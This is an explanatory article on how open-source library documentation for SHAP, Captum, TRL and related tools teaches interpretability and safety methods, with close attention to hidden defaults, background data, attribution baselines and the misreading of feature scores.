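# Open-source library documentation as teaching material for AI safety methods

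## What library documentation is and who learns from it

Library documentation consists of the tutorials, worked examples, background articles and function descriptions that software developers publish with a code library to help other programmers use it. In machine learning it also serves as teaching material, since a student can copy an example from a library's website and run a research method without having read the paper that introduced it.

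Students have used library documentation to learn several methods from AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. SHAP and Captum explain the predictions of trained models. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) contains attacks that slightly alter an input to make a model give a wrong answer, and defences against them. Hugging Face's TRL trains language models on example answers, human preferences or rewards. TransformerLens gives researchers access to the computations inside a language model, and Inspect tests a language model's abilities and behaviour. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 measure whether a model's decisions differ between groups of people.

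SHAP and most of Captum use feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. If a model predicts a person's income, the scores show how much age, education and marital status each moved the prediction. TRL is for post-training, the training a language model gets after pretraining on large amounts of text. Zhu's *Post-training of LLMs*, an open online course, covers three methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and online reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives scores for them.

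### Libraries and their interfaces

Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues (2013), in *API design for machine learning software*, describe a library as a set of functions and classes that people import into programs of their own. They were writing about scikit-learn, a general machine learning library for Python that dates from 2007. A user's code reaches the library through its application programming interface, or API: the functions, the classes and the arguments that they accept. Their example of training a classifier takes two lines once the user has imported the class:

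```
clf = LogisticRegression(penalty="l1")
clf.fit(X_train, y_train)
```

The first line creates the classifier and the second trains it on data. The user has made one choice about the method, the type of penalty that keeps the model's coefficients small. The library uses its default for C, the setting that controls how strong the penalty is. To try a different algorithm, such as a random forest, the user changes only the class name. This is convenient, but it also means that a student can switch between two algorithms without knowing how either one works.

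From early on, the scikit-learn project required developers to supply documentation and examples for every feature. Buitinck and colleagues report that the online documentation had 37,000 unique visitors a month by 2013, though this count doesn't distinguish people learning the subject from people looking up a function argument at work.

### Four kinds of documentation

Readers who are studying need different documentation from readers who are working. *Diátaxis* (Procida, 2026), a scheme for organising technical documentation, separates these two groups, and also separates text that guides action from text that provides knowledge. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of documentation.

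| Kind | What the reader gets | Reader is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | A guided exercise | Studying | *Getting started with Captum*: train a small network on Titanic passenger data, then work out which features mattered |
| How-to guide | Steps towards a specific goal | Working | TRL's guide to reducing memory use |
| Explanation | Background and reasons | Studying | TRL's guide to understanding training logs |
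| Reference | Exact facts about the code | Working | SHAP's entry for its `Explainer` class and the arguments it accepts |

Real pages often mix these kinds of documentation. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page is part of TRL's reference material, but it opens with an overview and the abstract of the research paper behind the method. Procida blames a vast number of documentation problems on blurring these boundaries. The mixing may help students, though, because someone who came to look up one of the trainer's arguments at least sees the paper's title.

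The rules for tutorials matter most for teaching. Procida tells tutorial writers to "ruthlessly minimise explanation" and to "ignore options and alternatives". He argues that people learn by moving from concrete cases to general ideas, and that explanation breaks a beginner's concentration on the steps. For example, he says a tutorial that uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, needs only one clause saying that it is more secure, with a link to a longer article for later.

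That advice works well for HTTPS, where nearly every reader should make the same choice. It is riskier where the alternatives give different answers. For example, some attribution methods need a reference input to compare against, and a different reference can produce different scores. A writer who follows the advice will pick one and say little about it, so the reader needs the explanation page to learn that there was a choice. Researchers have studied separately whether learners go on to read such pages.

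Some teachers train students to notice when a page lacks the information they need. CU Information Science's *Technical Documentation*, a chapter of a course text, covers the same four kinds of documentation and has students find five facts about any function they use: its inputs, outputs, defaults, constraints and ways of failing. A student who finds only one example of usage and no list of parameters is on the wrong kind of page and should switch to the reference.

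### Defaults

A default is the value or method that a library uses when the user specifies none. "Sensible defaults" is one of the five design principles that Buitinck and colleagues set out for scikit-learn. They write, "The default value should cause the operation to be performed in a sensible way", meaning that it should give the user a reasonable first solution to build on. They intend the defaults to suit many common situations, so that people without expertise can get good results immediately. Later libraries adopted the principle too, including *TrueLearn* (2023), a library for personalised recommendations.

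Defaults also have practical uses. Rieck, in *The Power of Defaults*, points out that they keep an interface clean and let people simply try the software, which makes people more likely to use it. Another reason for defaults is scikit-learn's design. Its developers avoid creating new classes for anything other than learning algorithms, so users pass settings as plain numbers and strings. *Improving the Learnability of Machine Learning APIs by Semi-Automated API Wrapping* (2022) traces the library's long parameter lists to this policy, and adds that the code sometimes fails to check whether a value is valid. The paper proposes grouping related parameters into objects, but acknowledges that nobody has yet established which design is easier to learn. A beginner can hardly decide every setting in a long list, so most settings stay at their defaults.

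A default can also determine which method runs. When Buitinck and colleagues described scikit-learn in 2013, its logistic regression handled problems with several classes by one-vs-rest, which trains one classifier per class to separate it from all the others. The alternative, one-vs-one, trains a classifier for every pair of classes, or K(K−1)/2 classifiers for K classes, so ten classes require 45 classifiers instead of 10. A student who passed in data with ten classes and set no other arguments got one-vs-rest, possibly without hearing of one-vs-one.

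In ordinary prediction, a student who accepts an unsuitable default has some chance of seeing a bad score, because every scikit-learn predictor has a `score` method that grades its predictions on a batch of data. Feature attributions, however, seldom come with correct answers to compare against. PyTorch's *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021) introduces Captum as an easy way to understand which features contribute to a model's output. The code is easy to run, but if a default produces a misleading attribution, the program still finishes and the chart looks just as convincing. The problem can be worse with adversarial attacks, because a weak setting makes the attack fail and the model appear robust, which looks like a good result to the student.

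### How courses use the documentation

University and open courses assign this material in different ways, the most direct of which is to have students adapt a library's own example. The University of Idaho's *Homework Assignment 3*, from a 2023 course on adversarial machine learning, starts from an ART notebook on adversarial training, a defence in which a model is trained on both clean and attacked images. The notebook uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and students apply the method to 3,988 paintings by ten artists. They train a classifier, attack 100 test images in three ways, retrain with ART's `AdversarialTrainer` class and measure accuracy again. For full marks, accuracy under attack must be below 30% before the defence and above 50% afterwards, at least on the kind of attack used in the retraining.

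The instructor made the main choice explicit in the handout, which sets the perturbation budget, epsilon (the largest change an attack may make to the image), at 20/255 for two of the attacks. The library supplies working code, but students must also write about the trade-offs between training on small and large perturbations, and between using a fast attack and a stronger one that takes 40 to 80 minutes to prepare the training images.

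In UNC Charlotte's *ITCS 6101/8101 Homework 6* (2026), students receive finished scripts for post-training small language models with TRL, plus a link to the TRL documentation. One script uses DPO to train a model to call itself "Deep Qwen" instead of "Qwen". Students rework it so that the model answers English questions in Spanish. They build a preference dataset of 1,000 training examples, each with a question, a preferred Spanish answer and a rejected English answer. They also have to explain unexpected results in terms of the algorithm or the data, and support each hypothesis with evidence.

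The handout lists three default values for the trainers: the number of examples to load at a time, the number of batches to process before each update, and how often to print the training metrics. It does not include beta, which in DPO controls how strongly training holds the model to a frozen copy of its starting point, and therefore how much the preference data can change the model's behaviour. Unless the lectures cover beta, a student could complete the Spanish task without learning that the setting exists.

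Politecnico di Torino's *Lab 3b* (2026) gives defaults more attention. Students train a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then explain individual predictions with SHAP, following links to its reference pages for each function. In one step of the worked solution, students print the explainer object to find out which approximation SHAP uses by default. It is a permutation method, which estimates each feature's score by adding features in various orders. The code includes a comment warning that the chosen masker, the component that hides features from the model, assumes the features are independent.

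Even so, the solution leaves out some things a careful student might ask about. It computes scores for the same people three times and prints figures from the first two runs. For the first person in the data, the score for years of education is −0.040 in one run and −0.028 in the other, most likely because the method samples the orders at random. The notebook doesn't mention the difference. It also gives two incompatible accounts of what happens to a hidden feature. In one, SHAP replaces the feature with a summary statistic such as the mean, and in the other it averages over the background data, the sample of inputs that stands in for unknown features. These calculations generally give different scores for a random forest.

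Some courses use a library's list of classes as their syllabus. Skills Network says that students who take its guided online project, *Machine Learning Explainability*, will be able to use three SHAP classes: `LinearExplainer` for linear models, `TreeExplainer` for ensembles of decision trees and `GradientExplainer` for image networks. A lecture slide from San Diego State University presents TRL's trainer classes with short explanations. *Unit 2*, from the course material of the AI safety organisation BlueDot Impact, includes a resource called "Mech Interp Intro: TransformerLens, Induction Heads", in which the library comes before the concept. A course organised this way risks leaving out methods and warnings that are missing from the library.

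Other teachers assign documentation as reading and have students exercise judgement in their own writing. In *Explainable AI with Shapley value*, from Czech Technical University in Prague, students write no code. They draft a master's thesis proposal, with the SHAP documentation as one of three listed references, and have to discuss the choice of background data, dependence between features and the stability of the scores. They then defend the proposal in a short one-to-one discussion with the instructor. *Explaining CNNs*, an assignment on image classifiers that strongly recommends Captum, has students implement two attribution methods and write a tutorial on each for someone who knows only how such networks operate. These students write the explanation that Procida's rules would leave out of a tutorial.

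Teachers disagree about whether the software or the concept should come first, and many courses in the same subjects start with the concept. Adhikari requires Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* and organizes the course topics by its chapters. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* doesn't name a library, and its students recreate a key figure from a research paper and explain the reasoning behind it.

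A few handouts that use these libraries show that the practice exists at universities in the United States and Europe, but finding out how common it is would take a count across many syllabuses. Documentation may fill a gap in teaching, since *Explainability in machine learning* (2025) observes that machine learning courses concentrate on applying models and spend much less time on techniques for explaining them. A student who needs such a technique for a project may well have to learn it from the library's documentation.

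With any library, how much that student learns depends on which choices the student accepted by running the code as written, and which of those choices the developers explained where the student would see the explanation.

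## SHAP: explanations by Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is, according to its home page, a game theoretic approach that can explain the output of any machine learning model. A student can produce a chart with a few lines of code. The scores in the chart depend on how the library fills in features that it hides from the model, and the code often leaves that choice to a default.

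### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contributed different amounts. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output. Basu (2025), in *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, a tutorial paper from the SciPy conference, gives the formula for the score of feature i. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

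```
φ(i) = sum over every S that leaves out i of

       |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!
       -------------------  ×  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
               n!
```

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the bracket on the right is the change in output from adding feature i to S.

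The fraction is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features are revealed to the model one at a time in a random order. With three features, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, each of the two sets with one feature has 1/6, and the set with two features has 1/3. These weights add up to 1, so the Shapley value is the average change that feature i makes across all orders.

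Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the total winnings, two players who always contribute the same amount get the same score, a player who never contributes gets zero, and a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's scores in each game. Many people call SHAP theoretically well founded because of these conditions.

The formula takes a lot of computation because each added feature doubles the number of sets. Eight features have 256 sets, and 20 features have more than a million. SHAP therefore includes several algorithms that either estimate the answer or use the structure of a particular type of model.

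### Filling in the unknown features

Shapley's theory assumes that v(S) is already known for every group of players S. A trained model doesn't supply these values. A model with eight inputs needs all eight before it can return anything, so someone has to decide what its output should be when only three are given. Basu defines the relevant symbol as the model's prediction function when only the features in S are used. This definition doesn't specify how to obtain such a function from a model that needs every feature.

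The simplest method is to replace the unknown features with values from other rows of data, ignoring any relationship between the known and unknown features. SHAP's developers call this "interventional" because it resembles setting some of the input values by hand. The alternative is to condition on the known features by averaging over the values that the unknown features usually take when the known ones have their observed values.

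These methods can disagree even for a simple model. Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and returns x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1. Both have a mean of 0, and both equal 1 for the person whose prediction we want to explain.

| Known features | Output with independent replacement | Output with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

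The two methods differ only in the row where x2 alone is known. Independent replacement draws x1 from the data without regard to x2, so the average output is 0. Conditioning uses the fact that x1 must be 1 whenever x2 is 1.

Two features can be added in two orders, and the Shapley value averages over both. Under independent replacement, x1 raises the output from 0 to 1 in both orders and x2 never changes it, so the attributions are (1, 0). Under conditioning, whichever feature comes first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs add up to 1, and each satisfies Shapley's conditions for its own version of v.

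The better answer depends on what the student wants to know. Independent replacement correctly shows that the model never uses x2, but it does so by feeding the model a combination that never occurs in the data, with x2 equal to 1 and x1 equal to something else. A complicated model may behave strangely on such inputs. Conditioning uses realistic inputs but gives credit to a feature the model ignores.

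Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither method is right for every purpose. Their examples are credit risk, where an applicant needs to know what the model responds to, and biological discovery, where a scientist wants to find features that carry information about the outcome. Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP, co-wrote the paper.

The documentation for shapr, a package for the R programming language, makes the choice more visible. It explains that Kernel SHAP, an algorithm that works with any model, assumes independent features, and that shapr extends it to dependent ones. The distinction has also confused experienced programmers. In a GitHub discussion about SHAP, one participant pointed out that the original papers described conditional expectations but approximated them by replacing feature values independently. The participant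 still had questions about what the library computed for trees.

### The introductory tutorial

A student who follows the SHAP (2018) documentation in order reaches a tutorial before any function reference. The front page file lists overviews before examples and examples before reference pages. *An introduction to explainable AI with Shapley values* is the first of the three articles in *Topical Overviews*.

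The tutorial starts with a linear regression that predicts house prices in California from eight features. It prints the model's coefficients and explains why they are a poor measure of a feature's importance. A coefficient depends on the unit of measurement, so the coefficient for a house's age would be much smaller if age were measured in minutes instead of years, although the model would be the same.

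Next it introduces partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is the height of this line at the house's value for that feature, minus the average prediction. This teaches the idea well because the student can read the score off a plot and check it by hand. A waterfall chart then shows how the scores add up, one feature at a time, from the average prediction to the prediction for one house.

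In between, the tutorial discusses the problem of unknown features. It gives both the conditional and interventional forms, describes the interventional form as usually preferable and easier to compute, and uses only that form from then on. A careful reader can see that there is a choice, but the tutorial has no example in which the two forms give different scores, so a student could easily dismiss the choice as a technicality. Adding the two-feature example above would take a few lines.

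The tutorial then moves to more flexible models, first an additive model that can fit curves and then boosted trees, in which features can interact. With the boosted trees, a feature's scores scatter vertically because the same value can have different effects for different houses. This order works well because the student sees one new complication at a time.

The tutorial then switches to census data and a logistic regression that predicts whether a person has a high income. It explains the same model twice, once in probabilities and once in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a high income to the probability of a low one. The effect of age is a straight line in log-odds and a curve in probabilities. A student who reads this part will understand why units matter, but someone who only copies the earlier code for trees will miss the lesson.

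The tutorial's last parts cover correlated features, which SHAP can group together, and a language model that classifies the sentiment of a text. The tutorial never shows the full Shapley formula. It also samples 100 houses as background data but doesn't sample another 100 to show how much the scores change.

### Defaults in the current release

The latest final version in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is 0.52.0, from 28 May 2026. The notes for a later SHAP pre-release, 0.53.0rc0, mention no changed defaults. The main defaults are:

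| Setting | Default | What a student may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| `algorithm` in `shap.Explainer` | `"auto"` | Which method produced the scores |
| `feature_perturbation` in `TreeExplainer` | `"auto"` | How SHAP filled in unknown features |
| `max_samples` for background data | 100 rows | That SHAP discarded the rest of a larger sample |
| `model_output` in `TreeExplainer` | `"raw"` | That the scores may be in log-odds |
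| `nsamples` in `KernelExplainer` | 2,048 plus twice the number of features | That the scores are estimates |
| `l1_reg` in `KernelExplainer` | `"num_features(10)"` | That only ten features can get a score |
| `max_display` in the bar, beeswarm and waterfall charts | 10 | The separate scores of the remaining features |

According to the reference page for the main SHAP interface, `"auto"` tries to choose the best algorithm for the model and the masker that hides its features. The page doesn't give the rule for choosing. In an older copy of SHAP's *_explainer.py*, the code checks whether a method specific to linear models fits, then one for trees, then one for additive models. If none fits, it computes exact values for up to ten features and uses the permutation method for more.

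Under this rule, a small change in the student's code can change the method. SHAP detects the trees if the student passes in a random forest itself, but if the student passes in the forest's `predict_proba` function, SHAP receives only a function that returns numbers and treats the model as a black box. This probably explains why students in the Politecnico di Torino lab found that SHAP had used a permutation method on a forest, and why their scores varied between runs. The tree method would have given the same scores on each run with the same background data.

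**Unknown features in trees.** With `"auto"`, `TreeExplainer` uses independent replacement if the student supplies background data and `"tree_path_dependent"` otherwise. According to the SHAP reference page, the second method follows the trees and uses the number of training examples that went down each path. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the method takes both branches and weights them by those counts.

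The path-dependent method differs from conditioning. In the two-feature example, suppose the model is a tree that splits only on x1. When x2 is known and x1 is not, the method still takes both branches and gets an average of 0, because the tree doesn't use x2. The attributions are (1, 0), whereas conditioning gives (0.5, 0.5).

The first two articles in the documentation differ in whether they supply background data, and neither points this out. The introductory tutorial supplies 100 rows for its boosted trees. The next article, on causal claims, calls `shap.Explainer(model)` without any, and Basu's code likewise calls `TreeExplainer` with the model alone. A student who copies from one article and then the other will change how SHAP treats unknown features by adding or deleting one argument.

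`TreeExplainer` checks by default that the scores add up to the model's output. This check catches programming errors, but a student can't use it to judge whether the treatment of unknown features suits the question. In the two-feature example, both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would pass.

When a student passes in a table of background data, the standard SHAP masker keeps at most 100 rows, chosen at random if the table is larger. The reference page lists 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rows as usually reasonable choices, while the page for `TreeExplainer` recommends 100 to 1,000. ModelOriented's R package *kernelshap* draws 200 rows when users supply no background data and have enough data to sample.

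A small sample makes the starting point of every explanation uncertain. If the model's predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the population, their average over 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.03, or three percentage points. With 1,000 rows, the standard error falls to about one percentage point. Individual feature scores also vary with the sample, and a student can see by how much by running the explanation again with different rows.

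SHAP users had trouble finding out about the 100-row limit. In May 2024, *improve transparency concerning background samples* (CloseChoice, 2024) proposed a warning that would tell users how to raise it. In the discussion of that code (SHAP, 2024), a user replied that the suggested fix did nothing for `TreeExplainer`, which still cut the data to 100 rows. Version 0.52.0 added a message, but only at the INFO level, which Python normally hides, so most students still won't see it.

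The word "masker" is another barrier. In a Stack Overflow question, *what is a masker when determining shap values in python*, a user wrote that they had working code but couldn't find a clear conceptual explanation in the documentation. Most articles they found online used trees, for which the argument is optional, and skipped it. The SHAP reference page for `KernelExplainer` adds to the confusion by calling the same input `data` in one place and then describing a `masker` argument that isn't in the function's list of arguments.

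That page does contain one of the clearest explanations of background data in the documentation. Since most models can't accept missing values, SHAP simulates a missing feature by replacing it with values from the background data. If the background is a single row of zeros, SHAP replaces missing features with zero, which could mean comparing a patient with an impossible one whose age and blood pressure are both zero.

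Classifiers built with XGBoost or LightGBM, two popular libraries for boosted trees, give their raw output in log-odds, while scikit-learn's random forests give probabilities. Two students who apply SHAP to different types of trees trained on the same data can therefore get charts in different units.

A score of 1 in log-odds doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability. It raises a prediction of 50% to about 73%, but one of 95% to only about 98%. The developers added a note that users must convert the sum of the scores before comparing it with predicted probabilities. `TreeExplainer` can also explain probabilities directly, but only with independent replacement, so a student who supplied no background data must first add some.

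`KernelExplainer` runs the model on many combinations of known and unknown features and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. By default, it selects ten features before fitting the regression and gives the others a score of zero. A student explaining a model with 30 features might conclude that the model ignores 20 of them, even though the explainer's default setting produced those zeros.

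The older default used a statistical criterion to drop features when SHAP had evaluated less than 20% of the possible combinations, and otherwise kept them all. For a model with 12 features, SHAP evaluates 2,072 of the 4,096 combinations by default, about half, so the older default would have scored all 12 features. The new one scores at most ten.

The common SHAP charts show ten rows and combine the remaining features into one. This is reasonable for a quick look, but the combined row may hide a feature of special interest, such as a person's sex in a hiring model. Basu raises the limit to 16 so that every feature in his bank data is visible.

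### Changes between versions

Two of these defaults changed in version 0.47.0, released on 5 March 2025. The default for `feature_perturbation` went from `"interventional"` to `"auto"`, and feature selection in `KernelExplainer` went from the 20% rule to ten features. The release notes describe the `feature_perturbation` change as a refactoring and don't list the `KernelExplainer` change under breaking changes. Students are more likely to find both on the reference pages.

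The developers had announced the feature selection change long before. A tutorial for Contextual AI, another explanation tool, includes a warning printed by an old copy of SHAP that the new behaviour would arrive in version 0.29. In the years between, anyone who read the warning could reasonably have believed that the change had already happened.

Version 0.45.0, from March 2024, changed what SHAP returns for a classifier with two outputs. It used to return a list, in which `shap_values[1]` held the scores for class 1. It now returns a single array, in which `shap_values[1]` holds the scores for the second person in the data. Code in old course materials may therefore stop with an error or pick out the wrong numbers.

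Search engines also sometimes lead to outdated pages. An old copy of the SHAP documentation, still available in June 2026, shows `"interventional"` as the default. A teacher can avoid most of these problems by specifying the library version in the assignment and having students state the main settings in their code, even when they match the default.

### The documentation's warning about causes

People often want to use SHAP to decide what to change in the world. The second article in the overviews, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, explains why this can go wrong. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, again including Lundberg, simulate 10,000 subscribers to a product and train boosted trees to predict who will renew.

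Surprisingly, the scores show that customers who report more bugs get higher predictions of renewal, and customers who receive larger discounts get lower ones. A manager who took the scores as advice would conclude that adding bugs and cancelling discounts would increase renewals.

Because Dillon and colleagues wrote the simulation, they know the true effects. Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. They also renew more often. The model has no data on how much a customer needs the product, so bug reports act as a proxy for it. But reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one has a small negative effect. Discounts slightly increase renewal, but sales staff give them to customers who are already likely to leave.

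Advertising is a harder case because the result doesn't look odd. The model predicts higher renewal for customers on whom the company spent more, but the true effect of advertising is zero. Advertising spending depends on monthly usage and on how recently the product was upgraded, which both affect renewal, so the model uses it as a single feature that summarises the two.

Here the company has measured everything it needs to correct the mistake. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning. They train one model to predict advertising from the other causes of renewal, and another to predict renewal from the same causes. Then they test whether the two models' prediction errors are related. The P-value is 0.85, so there is no evidence that advertising works. This method wouldn't solve the bug problem, because nobody measured the customers' need for the product.

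The article is very good teaching material because students can compare each score with the true effect, which they can almost never do with real data. It also includes a feature, the state of the economy, whose scores match the true effect because in this simulation it is unrelated to the other features and to anything hidden. The article's main weakness is its location, since a student who looks up `TreeExplainer` goes straight to the reference page, which doesn't include the warning.

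### How people read the scores

Researchers found problems with the use of SHAP well before the current release. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using SHAP and a tool for additive models from the InterpretML library. They watched 11 data scientists explore a model trained on data they had seeded with common problems, such as missing values, duplicate records and redundant features. They then surveyed 197 data scientists about charts from the tools.

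Many participants trusted the tools too much and used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took a polished chart, or a public tool's reputation, as evidence that the model was sound. The participants worked with data for a living, so beginners would probably not do better.

The study is partly out of date, since SHAP's interface and charts have changed since 2020 and students can now ask an AI assistant what a chart means. Its main findings also cover both tools together, so they don't measure SHAP alone. Still, users of any version of the library can accept a plausible chart too readily.

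A subtler problem in more recent tutorials is that a statement about the model becomes a statement about people. Basu trains boosted trees on 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaign. He reports from a SHAP chart that customers with higher account balances are more likely to open a term deposit, and that those the bank contacted more often during the campaign are less likely to. The chart actually shows that the model raises its prediction for the first group and lowers it for the second.

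The statements may well be true of the data too. But a bank that read the second one as advice would call people less often, even though the pattern may exist simply because reluctant customers need more calls. Basu also explains that he didn't tune the model because his aim was to demonstrate SHAP. That is fine for a demonstration, but a weak model gives less reason to believe that its patterns hold among real customers.

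Applied researchers are tempted to read SHAP this way because many accurate models have no coefficients to report. Business researchers, for instance, often want to know how a variable relates to an outcome, and an explanation method seems to show them. A cautious researcher would say that the model associates a feature with the outcome, report how well the model predicts new data, and base any recommendation on a separate causal method.

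In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2025) trained several types of model to identify people who had had a heart attack. The features that SHAP ranked highest differed between models, and correlation between features also affected the results. A medical paper that reports "the most important risk factors" from one model may therefore be reporting a property of that model.

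Researchers also use SHAP to decide which features to drop. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) shows that you can sometimes drop a feature with a high Shapley value without making predictions worse, and that removing one with a low value can make them worse. The two-feature example illustrates the first finding. With conditioning, x1 and its copy both score 0.5, yet a model retrained without one of them would predict just as well.

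### The impossibility theorem

For many questions about how a model will behave, even clear ones, a careful user with a suitable background cannot rely on the scores to predict the answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, a method for neural networks.

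An explanation method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average or baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, each score is the sum of the corresponding scores for those two models. Both properties are close to the conditions that originally made Shapley's formula attractive.

The theorem concerns questions such as "If this person's income were slightly higher, would the model's output go up?" A user answers yes or no by applying some rule to the SHAP scores. Bilodeau and colleagues add the user's accuracy when the correct answer is yes to their accuracy when it is no. Random guessing gives a total of 1. They prove that for a sufficiently flexible class of models, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better total.

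A model with one feature is enough to see why. Suppose its output for a person is 3 and its average output over the background data is 1, so the SHAP score is 2. Two models could fit this description, with one rising at that person's value and the other falling. The answer to the question would then be different for each model, even though the score is the same. The score compares the person with the background data, which may be far away, while the question is about what happens near that person's value.

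The result requires a model flexible enough to bend in this way. Neural networks easily meet that condition, but linear regression doesn't. With independent replacement, a feature's SHAP score in a linear model is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If a person's income is above average and its score is positive, a higher income must raise the prediction. The introductory tutorial can mislead a student partly because it builds intuition on linear regression, where a score can be read as a local effect, and then moves to models where, by the theorem, this reading is not guaranteed to hold.

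Defenders of SHAP can point out that this is a worst-case result. Any rule will fail for some models in a flexible class, but a given user's model may be smooth and well behaved. The scores also still correctly divide the output among the features. Dillon and colleagues, writing with SHAP's creator, recommend the tool for explaining what a model does and diagnosing potential problems, and someone looking for a suspicious feature to investigate doesn't need a guarantee about small changes.

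That defence seems right for exploration, but it gives up a use many people have in mind. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change, and an engineer checking a model for safety wants to know what it will do on a slightly different input. Neither can tell from the scores whether their model is one of the well-behaved ones. They would have to test it, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing so directly, by stating the question, changing the input accordingly and running the model again. For the question about income, a student can do this in about two lines of code, without SHAP.

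## Captum: a catalogue of attribution methods

Captum, a library for PyTorch models, collects many attribution methods, whereas SHAP derives its scores from one formula. A student can run most of Captum's methods with nearly the same code. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), who introduced the library in *Captum*, write that this makes it easy to compare methods and switch between them.

Most students probably meet integrated gradients first, because Captum's home page, the library's first tutorial and PyTorch's lesson on Captum all start with it.

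### Integrated gradients

A model's gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Gradients can fail as a measure of a feature's importance, as Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Once a network classifies a photo as a goldfinch with high confidence, a small change to a pixel barely affects the output, so the gradients can be tiny even for pixels that the network relies on heavily.

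Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and moving in a straight line to the actual input. It adds up the gradients along the way. For a model f, an input x and a baseline b, the score of feature i is:

```
                           1
IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i))  ×   ∫   ∂f/∂x(i) at the point b + α(x − b)   dα
                           0
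```

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The software approximates the integral by taking the gradient at a limited number of points.

For any baseline b, the exact integrated gradients scores sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. The gap between the sum of the computed scores and f(x) − f(b) therefore indicates how good the approximation is. Captum can return this gap, which it calls the convergence delta. If it is large, the student should use more points to approximate the integral.

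A small example shows how much attributions depend on the baseline. The function f(x1, x2) = (1 − x1) x2 outputs 1 at the input (0, 1). Its gradient is −x2 for the first feature and 1 − x1 for the second.

With a baseline of (0, 0), x1 stays at 0, so the first factor in the formula is zero and x1 scores 0. x2 rises from 0 to 1 with a gradient of 1, so it scores 1. With a baseline of (1, 1), x2 stays at 1 and scores 0, while x1 falls from 1 to 0 with a gradient of −1 and scores (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1.

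| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rows satisfy completeness, and the convergence delta would be close to zero in each. The model's output is also 0 at every baseline, so looking for a neutral output doesn't show which baseline to use either. Each row compares the input with a different baseline. The first explains why the output is higher at (0, 1) than at (0, 0), and only x2 differs between those two points.

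### Features that match the baseline

Because of the factor x(i) − b(i), a feature equal to its baseline always scores zero, however much the model depends on it. For images, a common baseline is solid black. Sturmfels and colleagues show a photo of a killer whale for which integrated gradients doesn't highlight the black parts of the animal. If the baseline is another colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead.

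Their medical example is more worrying. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's record shows a level of 0. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of 0, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

Captum's README, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, says that a zero score means the feature made no contribution. This is true only of the feature's contribution to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input. If the baseline is a black image, for example, black pixels score zero, and a student who reads the score as a statement about the model would conclude that the network ignores a whale's black skin.

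### What Captum tells students about baselines

Captum's developers describe the choice of baseline in different ways. The documentation page *Integrated Gradients* says that the library uses zero if the user provides no baseline. The README goes a little further: "Zero tensor can serve as a baseline for many tasks." But Kokhlikyan and colleagues write that the quality of the attributions from several methods depends on a baseline that "needs to be carefully chosen by the user".

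These statements are compatible, since zero may suit many tasks and still need checking in each one. But a student who follows the documentation will see the first two long before reading a workshop paper. The documentation page runs the method on a function from the original paper, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The page does not repeat the calculation with a baseline of (0, 1), which would give scores of 1 and 0 and show the student why the choice of baseline matters.

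The first tutorial, Captum's *Titanic Basic Interpret*, explains a network that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and calls zero a reasonable default for this task. In this data, a row of zeros describes a newborn who paid no fare, was neither male nor female, travelled in no class and boarded at no port, and no such passenger was in the training set.

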